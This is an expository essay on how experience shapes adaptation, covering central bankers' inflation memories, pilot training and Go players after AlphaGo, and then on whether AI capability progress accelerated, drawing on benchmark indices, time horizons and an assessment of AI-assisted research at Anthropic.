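In 2011 Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel reported that households that had lived through poor stock returns took less financial risk. But poor returns also leave people with less money, which could make them cautious whatever returns they expect in future. Central bankers are a clearer test because they vote on interest rates for a whole country and have a professional staff to tell them about the past.

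Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2017), in *The Making of Hawks and Doves*, tested whether central bankers still give extra weight to their own lives. They used a later version of the rule that Malmendier and Nagel had developed for households. In simplified form, it is the delta rule with a learning rate that falls as a person ages:

new estimate = old estimate + (θ ÷ age) × (latest inflation − old estimate)

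Age is the number of quarters since birth, and the person updates the estimate every quarter. The constant θ (theta) determines how heavily the person weights recent events relative to distant ones. If θ is 1, the person weights every quarter of life equally, as the loan officer weighted past cases. Malmendier and Nagel estimated θ at 3.044 from a survey of American consumers. At that value, the weight on each year rises roughly with the square of the person's age at the time, so a year lived at 50 counts about four times as much as one lived at 25. Events before birth get no weight. Under the full rule, the person also estimates how long bursts of inflation tend to last.

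Suppose two bond investors are 25 and 60 years old. Inflation was 8% while the older one was aged 25 to 35, just before the younger one was born, and has been 2% for the rest of their lives. Inflation now returns to 8% and stays there. The table shows the inflation rate each investor expects.

| Years since inflation returned to 8% | Investor aged 25 at the start | Investor aged 60 at the start |
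|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 3.9% |

The older investor starts closer to the truth, because about 12% of the weight in the estimate still comes from the earlier inflation. But the younger one has a learning rate of about 3% a quarter, compared with 1.3%, and catches up within two years. While inflation was 2%, the older investor's memory of the earlier period also kept their expectations too high. Under this rule, people who lived through an old regime have less accurate expectations until it returns, when they get a head start but are soon overtaken by younger people.

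### Central bankers and the inflation they remember

The Federal Open Market Committee sets American interest rates. In 2014 the New York Times noted that inflation had averaged 3.8% during the adult life of Charles Plosser, a member who was about to retire and who leaned towards higher rates to hold down inflation. It had averaged 2.5% during the adult life of Narayana Kocherlakota, the youngest member and the most outspoken supporter of more stimulus.

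Malmendier and colleagues collected 7,350 votes from March 1951 to January 2014, including 265 hawkish dissents and 160 dovish ones. They used the full rule to calculate what inflation each member would expect from personal experience alone, then compared members at the same meeting, who all faced the same economy. These forecasts typically differed by only about 0.1 percentage points. A member whose forecast was higher by that amount was 1.2 percentage points more likely than usual to cast a hawkish dissent, from a base of about 4%, and 0.8 points less likely to cast a dovish one, from a base of about 2.4%.

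Around 1980 the youngest members had the highest experience-based forecasts, because the inflation of the 1970s made up more of their lives. From the mid-1980s younger members adjusted more quickly to low inflation and the order reversed, so growing older does not explain the pattern. The researchers also controlled for each member's age, sex and role, and for the party of the president in office when the member was appointed. In 4,298 speeches by 86 members, the same person sounded slightly more hawkish when the inflation they had lived through implied a higher forecast, which fixed differences in temperament can't explain.

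Henry Wallich had the most extreme history. He was born in Germany in 1914 and lived through the hyperinflation of the early 1920s, when prices rose by tens of thousands of percent in one month. He sat on the committee from 1974 to 1986 and dissented more often than anyone else in the Federal Reserve's history. Of the 26 dissents that Malmendier and colleagues identified, 24 were hawkish. He is only one case, but his dissents fit the general pattern.

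This evidence doesn't show whether experience made the votes better or worse, but the members' own inflation forecasts are more informative. Malmendier and colleagues estimate that members gave their experience-based forecasts a weight of at least 37% when they departed from the staff's forecast. Christina and David Romer found in 2008 that the committee's departures from the staff forecast made its forecasts less accurate. These findings suggest that personal experience misled members on average, although some departures must have had other causes.

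The researchers also roughly calculated what the committee would have done if it had relied on the staff forecast alone. Interest rates in the 2000s would often have been half a point to a full point lower. It is debatable whether that would have been better, since lower rates might have added to the housing boom.

### When an old regime returns

Experience may protect people when the new regime resembles one they have lived through and mislead them when it doesn't. The bond managers fit the first part of this well. The two crises had different causes, and the earlier one had little to do with housing, but in both the price of risky debt collapsed suddenly after years of calm. Central bankers' forecasts roughly fit the second part. In the calculations, the older members adjusted more slowly when inflation fell and stayed low.

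The banks only partly fit this pattern. Those that did worst in 1998 did worst again in the later crisis, even though it was similar in ways that mattered to them, with forced sales and a sudden loss of short-term funding. So besides facing a similar crisis, the people who remember the last one need to be able to act on what they learned, and be willing to make the sacrifices this requires while times are good.

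The reasoning can also become circular, because after the event it is easy to call two crises alike if veterans did well and different if they did badly. LTCM's partners had been through earlier turmoil, and it became obvious only in hindsight that this experience was the wrong preparation. For a fair test, researchers have to predict beforehand whose experience should help. The inflation rule makes this possible because it converts each person's past into a number before the vote.

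The return of high inflation in 2021 would be a good occasion for such a test. The votes that Malmendier and colleagues studied end seven years earlier, but their rule suggests what to expect. In the simplified form above, a central banker who was 60 at the start of 2021 would have given only about 4% of the total weight to the years from 1973 to 1982, and one who was 75 would have given them about 7%. By then, even people who had lived through the great inflation would have had little head start from it. If some of them did see the danger sooner, they were probably using their knowledge of how inflation works, and not just an average of what they had seen.

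Memories also disappear as people leave. Only 31% of the bond managers active in 2007 had managed a fund through 1998. But fund companies seem to have kept some of the lesson. Inexperienced managers held less of the new mortgage securities if they worked for a company whose bond funds had done badly in 1998. Senior colleagues may have told them about that year, or the company may have tightened its rules.

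Formal training was also associated with caution. Funds whose managers had all passed the exams to become Chartered Financial Analysts held 2.2 points less of these securities than funds where none had, after allowing for other differences. The difference looked larger for inexperienced managers, but the evidence for that was weak. Training may not explain the caution, since people who choose to take difficult exams may be more careful to begin with.

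## What adaptive experts do differently and whether it can be taught

Employers and teachers would like to prepare people for changes they have never seen. Researchers have many ideas about how to do this but much less evidence. In *Adaptive Skill as The Conditio Sine Qua Non of Expertise*, Ward, Gore and colleagues started from 1,995 abstracts and collected 140 publications that dealt explicitly with expertise and adaptation. They found that this literature was largely conceptual and contained few data.

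### From surprise to a new procedure

The components that researchers propose form a loop. An adaptive expert notices that an expectation has failed, doubts their current reading of the situation, reasons from causes to a better one, tries a new procedure and learns from the result. The loan officer might start this process when two borrowers with long service at the town's main employer miss payments in the same month. The officer could blame bad luck, or could ask why long service mattered. It indicated a steady income because the employer was stable, so the officer would need to check whether the employer still is. The officer might then ask applicants who work there about their savings, and later see whether those with savings repaid more reliably.

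*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle and surprise* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) describes surprise as a response to a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive, including when something expected fails to happen. Surprise can make it harder to notice what matters most, because it draws attention to whatever is most striking. A larger mismatch also takes longer to make sense of. Startle, by contrast, is a reflex set off by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and it can impair a person's thinking for 30 to 60 seconds.

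People who notice that something is wrong may still misread it. In 2009 the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during a stall, when the wings had stopped producing enough lift. Pulling back raises the nose, but a pilot should lower it in a stall. According to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*, the crew also overrode the automatic safety system, and the aircraft crashed.

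Paul Feltovich, Rand Spiro and Richard Coulson studied how medical students learn difficult material and concluded that learners tend to oversimplify. They treat a changing process as static, or parts that affect one another as separate. When evidence contradicts this simple picture, learners hold on to it by explaining the evidence away with arguments the researchers called "knowledge shields". In 1997 the researchers applied these ideas to experts in complex and changing fields. In medicine, two patients with the same diagnosis may need different combinations of ideas to explain their condition, so a single simple model of the disease will sometimes mislead. They recommend studying many varied cases from several points of view and including the complications from the start.

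*How Experts Differ from Novices*, a chapter in *How People Learn*, describes a historian who revised his first interpretation. Sam Wineburg, who studies how people learn history, asked two historians to interpret documents about Abraham Lincoln's view of slavery. One was a Lincoln specialist and found them easy. The other worked on a different period and was soon confused by statements that seemed to contradict each other. At first he explained the contradictions as a group of future teachers had, by assuming that Lincoln behaved like a modern politician with speech writers and an image to protect. The future teachers stopped there, but the historian began to suspect that the contradictions came from his own ignorance of the nineteenth century, and he reread the documents with that in mind. By the end he had reached roughly the interpretation the specialist had started with.

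He had little of the relevant knowledge, but he knew how historians find it and when they should distrust an easy explanation. The two usually go together, and his case separates them, though he is only one person.

An understanding of causes then narrows down what to try. Hatano and Inagaki's farmer had this kind of understanding, but the greenhouse gardener did not. Experts can also adapt by changing their goal instead of their procedure. Ward and colleagues count such a change as adaptation if it is timely, as when a pilot with a failing engine gives up on the planned destination and lands at the nearest airfield.

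### Efficiency and innovation

If experts need both practised procedures and the ability to depart from them, a teacher has to decide how much time to give to each. *Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* (Schwartz, Bransford and Sears, 2005) treats efficiency and innovation as two separate dimensions. Rebello's *Can We Assess Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer?* summarises efficiency as applying prior knowledge to new situations quickly and accurately, and innovation as questioning assumptions, letting go of prior knowledge and generating new ideas. A novice is low on both, a routine expert is high only on efficiency, and an adaptive expert is high on both. People with many new ideas but no efficient skills are not adaptive experts, because they have to work out even the simple parts of a problem from scratch.

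On this view, practice risks making people rigid only when they practise one solution so early and so exclusively that they never see what problem it solves. Schwartz and colleagues therefore want learners to develop on both dimensions together.

Rebello objects that efficiency and innovation are hard to tell apart in a test, because which one a task calls for depends on what the person already knows. Physics lecturers may regard the problems at the end of a textbook chapter as routine, but students may not. The same exam question can therefore measure efficiency in a strong student and innovation in a weak one. This is a serious difficulty in scoring experts on innovation, because a problem that is new to one may be familiar to another.

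### Testing whether people are ready to learn

Most tests of transfer measure whether people can solve a new problem with what they already know. Schwartz and colleagues call this "sequestered problem solving" because people have no access to other information and no chance to try an idea and revise it. Instead, they propose tests of preparation for future learning, which measure how well people learn something new when they have the means to do so.

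An exercise designed by Kay Burgess shows the difference. Burgess asked fifth-graders and college students to devise a plan to increase the number of bald eagles in their state. The college students wrote better sentences, but both groups' plans were unworkable. Burgess then asked both groups what they would like to know. The fifth-graders asked about the eagles themselves, such as what they eat and how big they are. The college students asked what kind of ecosystem supports eagles, what had caused their decline and whether other animals would have to recover first.

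School principals later attempted the same exercise, and all but one, a former biology teacher, also failed to produce a workable plan. Some suggested raising chicks in a zoo and releasing them, unaware that young eagles can become attached to humans. But the principals distrusted their own comparisons with other animals and began looking up information online without being told to. They also thought about how to win local support, which few college students had mentioned.

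This doesn't yet show that the principals or the college students would have ended up with better plans. Nobody followed the college students to see where their questions led, and the principals' workshop ended while they were still making progress. Good questions are a promising sign of readiness to learn, but a test of preparation for future learning has to include a period in which people learn.

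Schwartz and a colleague ran such a test in 2004 with ninth-graders studying statistics. The students needed a way to compare results measured on different scales, such as a high jump and a long jump, by how far each stood out from other athletes' results. Some tried to invent a method and were not given the correct answer. Others saw a method demonstrated and practised it. All the students later took a test that included a harder problem of the same type. For half of each group, the test also included a worked example before that problem, showing a method they could use.

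Without the worked example, about a third of students solved the harder problem, whichever lesson they had received. With it, about 60% of those who had tried to invent a method succeeded, compared with about a third of those who had practised one. An ordinary test, with no worked example, would have shown no difference between the lessons. Trying to invent a method had apparently helped students see what the worked example was for, although it had not taught them how to solve the problem.

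LearnLab's *IPL Instructional Principles* notes that Kirschner, Sweller and Clark object to any form of discovery activity and regard direct instruction as always superior. That objection has less force here, because the students who invented solutions first received instruction afterwards. Stronger contrary evidence comes from research described in TIE, a publication for international schools, in which studying a worked solution generally prepared learners better than trying to invent one. Inventing seemed to motivate them and show them what they did not know, but worked solutions gave them basic knowledge in a more usable form. Asking people to struggle first therefore does not reliably help, because the result depends on whether they know enough to struggle productively and whether a good explanation follows.

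The timing of a test matters, as it did for the loan officer after a structural break. Schwartz and colleagues point out that when people switch to a new word processor, for example, what they learned on the old one often hurts their performance at first but helps after some practice.

### Pilots who met familiar emergencies in unfamiliar form

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but those sessions can be highly predictable. In 2013 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested whether pilots could still use these skills when the circumstances changed. They gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that regular training covers: a stall, an engine failure on take-off, and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind that is dangerous near the ground). Each pilot faced each emergency both as training usually presents it and unexpectedly.

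The pilots responded correctly and much alike when the emergencies came in the usual form. When the same emergencies came as a surprise, their responses were slower and less appropriate, and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. Aviation Week's *NASA Tackles Memorized Pilot Training* describes them as seasoned Boeing 747 captains and first officers, and says the results suggest that pilots in general are not gaining expertise in unexpected problems from their regular training.

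The pilots knew the procedures, but predictable training had not required them to recognise the emergency and choose among responses, because they already knew what was coming. A separate simulator test of 16 airline pilots found a similar pattern. Their instrument scanning and aircraft handling were mostly intact even if they rarely practised them, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display.

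Researchers in the Netherlands then tested whether a different kind of practice helps. They recruited 20 airline pilots, who averaged more than 8,000 flying hours, and put them in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft, a type most of them did not usually fly. All practised 14 short flights with a failed engine or a faulty rudder. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated the same failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure kept alternating, while its timing, the side affected and the wind also changed. Both groups spent about half an hour at the controls.

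In the main test, at an unfamiliar airport, the right engine began to lose power as the aircraft sped up along the runway, and later in the flight the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both problems separately, but never a landing with the two combined. Below about 80 knots, the control surfaces could no longer counteract the stronger engine's push to one side. A pilot who understood this would keep the speed up or use little power while landing.

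| | Varied, unpredictable practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Landed somewhere else | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |

Three pilots from the predictable group felt the controls failing and added power, which made the problem worse. Both groups took about the same time to identify the engine failure, so the varied group's advantage did not come from spotting it faster. The pilots with varied practice seem to have understood better how power, speed and control affect one another. They had also been slower to identify some of the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the courses by practice performance would have preferred the predictable one, even though it prepared pilots less well.

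The groups were small, and the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasts because the test came shortly after practice. Three pilots in the varied group had briefly lost control during practice, which may have taught them something the others missed, but the difference between the groups remained when the researchers excluded those three from the analysis.

The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually went wrong. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault and the predictable group took 136, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With nine usable results in each group, the test could have missed a moderate benefit. But the contrast with the main test suggests that the pilots had learned how a particular kind of failure works, and there was little sign that they had become better at handling surprises in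 general.

A later experiment with 40 airline pilots compared two ways of practising recovery from a stall. One group caused the stall themselves and felt it develop past the first alarms, although the standard procedure is to recover at once. The other group started from a paused simulation and recovered as soon as it resumed. In a surprise test, the group that had felt the stall develop lowered the nose less aggressively. They also seemed better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference was not quite clear, and they felt more time pressure. The researchers judged the effects positive overall. This fits the idea that people should see why a procedure exists, though the results are much less striking than nine landings against two.

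### Go professionals and the superhuman programs

Pilots in a simulator adapt within minutes. Professional players of Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, adapted over several years as they found that much of what their profession believed could be improved. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Programs stronger than any human soon became available to everyone, and professionals could use them to check any move.

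Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional Go players since 1950. The quality of the players' decisions changed little for decades, then rose after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that had not been recorded before in the same position, and these new moves were better than earlier novel moves. So players did more than memorise the programs' usual openings, though they surely memorised some of them.

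Sukwoong Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves that professional Go players made before and after the release of a strong Go program. They found that move quality improved most early in the game, where it is hardest to calculate what will follow, and that younger players improved more than older ones.

This is some of the most direct evidence that long experience goes with slower adaptation in a real profession. But older players may also have spent less time with the programs, been less comfortable with software or had fewer career years left to benefit. The finding also concerns improvement, and does not show that younger players became better than older ones who had earlier been equally strong.

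Adapting was also easier in Go because the rules stayed the same and a player who doubted an old principle could test it against a program the same day. Loan officers and central bankers have no comparable way to test a new idea, and may wait years to find out whether it was right.

### A separate ability or more expertise

Ward and colleagues hold that nobody counts as an expert without being able to adapt. This is a reasonable standard for a profession, especially one whose members face unstable conditions, but it leaves open whether adaptive skill is anything more than deep knowledge of a field. The chess experiments suggested that it might not be, since the strongest players, who knew the most, were also the most flexible.

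Defenders of adaptive expertise as a separate concept need evidence of people who are equally good at routine work but differ when the work changes. A study of Brazilian bookmakers, cited by Schwartz and colleagues, comes close to providing it. Bookmakers with more and less schooling handled ordinary bets in much the same way, but those with more schooling could devise methods for unusual ones. The results for the Dutch pilots also fit the distinction, since the group that did worse in practice did better afterwards. Both findings count against the idea that a single scale of expertise, measured on familiar tasks, can predict who will adapt.

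A sceptic can accept this and still doubt that there is a general adaptive ability. Schooling may have given the bookmakers useful mathematics, and varied practice gave the pilots a better grasp of uneven engine power. The adaptable people may simply have known something relevant that the routine task did not require. They may also have differed in general mental ability. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, examine the role of general ability in expert performance, while accepting that knowledge and skills specific to a field contribute substantially. But general ability does not obviously explain adaptability. In Lang and Bliese's experiment, the performance of people with higher general ability fell more when the task changed, and they showed no sign of relearning faster.

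To test for a general ability to adapt, researchers would have to change the same people's work in two unrelated ways and see whether those who coped well with one change also coped well with the other, after allowing for their routine skill. The pilots' airspeed test was a small step in this direction and gave little support to a general ability. The historian is better evidence for an ability that transfers, because he applied his profession's habits to a period he did not know, though he was still reading historical documents. The evidence supports teaching people the causes at work in their own field and the habit of asking whether a case still fits. It gives little reason to expect that someone who adapts well in one field will adapt well in an unrelated one.

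### Measuring it before the change comes

Employers would like to know in advance who will adapt to change, but the usual definition of adaptive expertise does not help them. Bohle Carbonell and Dailey-Hebert define it as the ability to keep performing at an expert level in novel situations, which employers can observe only once such a situation has arrived. Calling someone adaptive because they did well after a change does not explain why they did well.

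Ordinary assessments are a poor way to identify adaptive experts. In Casner's experiment, the pilots performed much alike on the familiar versions of the emergencies and very differently on the unexpected ones, so the familiar versions could hardly have shown who would respond well to a surprise. Real emergencies are too rare to show this either. Fatal accidents fell from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent years, according to *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees*. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, expect the remaining surprises to become rarer and more unlike one another as automation improves. They also listed what crews did well in events that ended safely. The list is useful for training, but finding out which behaviours affected the outcome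 would also require checking how often crews did the same things in events that ended badly.

A simulated change is the best available test, but scoring it is harder than it looks. The obvious measure is how far each person's performance drops. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers two sets of files, one under familiar conditions and one under altered conditions. Each set has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between officers and the rest is chance. People who do well on one tend to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.6. If scores are equally spread out on both sets, the reliability of the drop is

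(0.8 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.5

Although both tests are fairly good, half the variation in the adaptation measure is chance, because subtracting one score from the other removes much of the real skill they share and keeps the random error in both. If the correlation between the scores were 0.7, the reliability would fall to a third. The bank would need to use longer tests or test officers on several different changes before it could rank them individually, though it could still compare the average results of two training courses.

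A simulated change also tests only what its designer thought of, and it no longer surprises people who have heard about it. The bank could learn more by letting the officers look things up, ask questions and see how some of the altered loans turned out, then testing them again on new files. That would measure how fast they relearn as well as how much their performance drops. It still wouldn't show whether an officer who quickly works out that an employer is in trouble would notice as quickly that house prices had stopped rising.

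## Whether the pace of AI progress has broken from its earlier trend

AI capability has no standard unit like the dollar, so researchers had to construct one before they could ask whether progress has sped up. They start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models. A single benchmark covers only a short stretch of progress, since early models all score close to zero and later ones all score close to 100%.

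Epoch AI, a research organisation, therefore combined about 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The calculation gives each model a number for capability, and each benchmark one number for difficulty and another for how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. Benchmarks of overlapping difficulty make it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

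METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR (2026) explains that this is not how long a model can work unsupervised, because models usually finish these tasks much faster than people do. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

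### Fitting a line with a bend

To test for a break in a trend, a researcher can compare a straight line with one that bends once:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

Here y is the best score any model has reached by time t, and τ (tau) is the date of the break. The last term is zero until that date and then grows with the time since, so the slope is b before the break and b + c after it. For any given τ, least squares finds the values of a, b and c with the smallest total squared error. The researcher repeats this for many possible dates and keeps the one with the smallest error. A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, since c could be zero, so the improvement in fit must be large enough to justify the two extra quantities, c and τ.

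Epoch AI looked at 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted trend lines to the 17 that had set a new record. It tested 5,000 candidate dates for a break in the trend, and April 8, 2024 gave the best fit.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ECI points a year before the break | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| ECI points a year after the break | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
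| Date of the break | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The bend removed roughly 40% of the squared error. After a standard penalty for the extra parameters, the data supported the bent line by a factor of 5.7. Someone who initially gave a break a 50% chance should then be 85% sure of it, and someone who gave it a 10% chance should be 39% sure. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence, and the true factor is probably somewhat lower, because such penalties tend to be too small when a researcher has picked the best of thousands of dates.

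The earlier trend of 8 points a year was also uneven. In Epoch's data, the best score rose from 104 in December 2021 to 126 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and then gained less than two points in the next 13 months. Part of the acceleration in 2024 may therefore be progress resuming after a pause. The early scores are too imprecise to settle this, though Epoch found much the same result when it left out models from before 2023.

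If the break is real, a forecaster who kept using the old slope of 8 points a year would have predicted a gain of 16 points over two years, when the new slope of 15 points a year gives 30. That 14-point gap equals 21 months of progress at the old pace. The interval for the speed-up is wide, however, and at its two ends the two-year gap would equal about 7 months or just over four years of progress at the old pace.

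The break would have been hard to see at the time. Six months after it, the two trend lines were only 3.5 points apart, a smaller gap than the uncertainty in a single model's score. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, for example, scored 127, with an interval from 117 to 130. Epoch reports that its method reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months in simulated data, but those simulations had one clean break. In the real data, the interval for the date of the 2024 break covers 17 months.

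### Time horizons and two other measures

Epoch fitted the same kind of line to METR's time horizons and found that they rose 40% faster from October 2024 onward. If the time horizon had been doubling every seven months, it would now double every five. The best model in October 2024 had a time horizon of about 30 minutes. Two years later, the time horizon would be about 5 hours at the old pace and about 14 hours at the new one.

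*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. At the old pace, even the bottom of that range would have been reached eight months later. Other estimates of the speed-up are larger than 40%. *METR Time Horizons*, which uses a later version of METR's tasks, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. That is about twice as fast on the logarithmic scale METR uses.

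Progress might have sped up at a bend in the trend, jumped once, or accelerated smoothly all along. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore compares eight kinds of curve on four measures: the ECI, the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the following months, then added another observation and repeated the process. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to data the researcher has already seen.

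On three of the four measures, a single straight line did worse than the best alternative, which used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer, started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data do not show which shape is right.

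WeirdML showed no break. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained models for these conditions. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a real break could easily have gone undetected.

### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

A second possible break came a year and a half after the first. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying whether its research had sped up. They saw results from unreleased models, along with data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024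 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

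METR also guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Readers have to take this estimate largely on trust, whereas the 1.9 figure at least has a published graph behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from getting information that could help them. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. The redactions are no reason to think the conclusion false, since METR was free to publish its main findings and to disclose how far they rested on hidden evidence.

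Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that anyone who looks only at the released models on that graph can argue for a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, and no other change of pace. The unreleased models count against this. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep also fit the data quite well.

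Lang and Bliese separated an immediate drop in performance from a change in the pace of learning, and forecasters of AI progress need a similar distinction. A one-time jump of 7 points and a slope steeper by 7 points a year lead to the same score after one year. After two years the scores are 7 points apart, and the difference keeps growing. With only a year of data since October 2025, it is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's gain came from a jump and how much from a steeper slope.

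### What could have caused the speed-up

The leading explanation for the apparent break in 2024 is reinforcement learning. A model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The method works best when a computer can check the answer, as it can for most mathematics and code. OpenAI used it to train o1-preview, a reasoning model released in September 2024. Developers also began letting models use far more computing power on each answer. Epoch points out that these changes arrived within a few months of each other, so trend data cannot separate their effects.

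Epoch's best estimate for the ECI break is five months before o1-preview, and the interval around it ends in August, also before o1-preview. The method may explain this, because a fitted line that can bend but not jump will tend to bend early if scores jump later. But some of the improvement came from sources other than reasoning. In Epoch AI's data, the best score of a non-reasoning model rose by 7 points between May 2024 and early February 2025, or about 9.5 points a year, which is slightly faster than the old slope but much slower than the new one.

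AI's help with research is a poor explanation for the 2024 break in the ECI. In METR's first experiment on the subject, run between February and June 2025, experienced programmers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI tools. Popst argues that the break came at least 18 months before AI coding tools sped up anyone at the leading companies.

By 2026 the case is much stronger. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, compared that output with 2021–2024 and calculated that coding tools alone had more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though others at METR disagree. A controlled experiment would be better evidence,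 but METR's second one became unreliable because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

Doubling researchers' output would not be enough to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more research labour it would take. Capability grows through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one unit, better methods must contribute three to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If the rate of discovery depends on the square root of labour times the square root of the computing power used for experiments, tripling that rate with labour alone takes nine times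 as much labour. Cotra allows for gentler assumptions and gets a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out faster.

Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure. But people are often bad at judging their own speed-up, and the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. The calculation is most useful for checking claims that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, since they imply that it has also multiplied researchers' labour several times over.

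The main rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to catch up with a change OpenAI made in 2024. After METR's assessment came out, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and soon made up most of the record-setters, so the industry's trend sped up too. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when they had one about as large and sudden as OpenAI's. Each company had therefore doubled its pace once, rather than the whole industry doubling its pace twice. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused the first break, it may also have caused the second.

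This fits the public scores well, and METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. But METR claims that AI accounts for most of the faster pace now. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident the faster pace is not explained by faster growth in the computing power used for training, but the delayed effect of a better training method could still explain it.

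### Whether the scale produced the break

All these slopes depend on the units. On the kind of statistical scale Epoch uses, equal steps in capability multiply a model's odds of solving a given problem by the same factor, but they need not represent equal gains in ability at every level. If a critic counted each point above the April 2024 record as 8/15 of a point, every model would keep its rank and the break would disappear.

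Other scales show other shapes. *AI in 2025* compares the three that its author distrusts least. The ECI rose linearly, time horizons on software tasks grew exponentially, and growth on ADeLe had slowed to roughly linear since o1. Time horizons have the same problem, even though minutes look like a more natural unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

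The objection doesn't show that the break is an illusion, though it is right that a claim like "AI is improving twice as fast" is true only relative to a scale. To remove the bend, a scale would have to change its units at exactly the level models had reached in early 2024, and there is no independent reason to choose such a scale. Fithian's correction probably makes the later speed-up in time horizons larger, because the best models had crossed nearly all of the easy stretch by October 2024, Epoch's date for the break. A forecaster also needs only a scale on which the old trend was reasonably straight and then stopped predicting new results. The evidence would be more convincing if Epoch and METR had chosen their scales before 2024, but both developed them in 2025.

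The benchmarks changed along with the models, which is a harder problem. Developers train models for mathematics and programming because computers can check the answers, and benchmark designers favour such tasks for the same reason. The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all concentrate on these tasks, as Epoch acknowledges, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measures. METR also replaced flawed tasks and added longer ones in early 2026, and the trend it estimated was much faster after that update.

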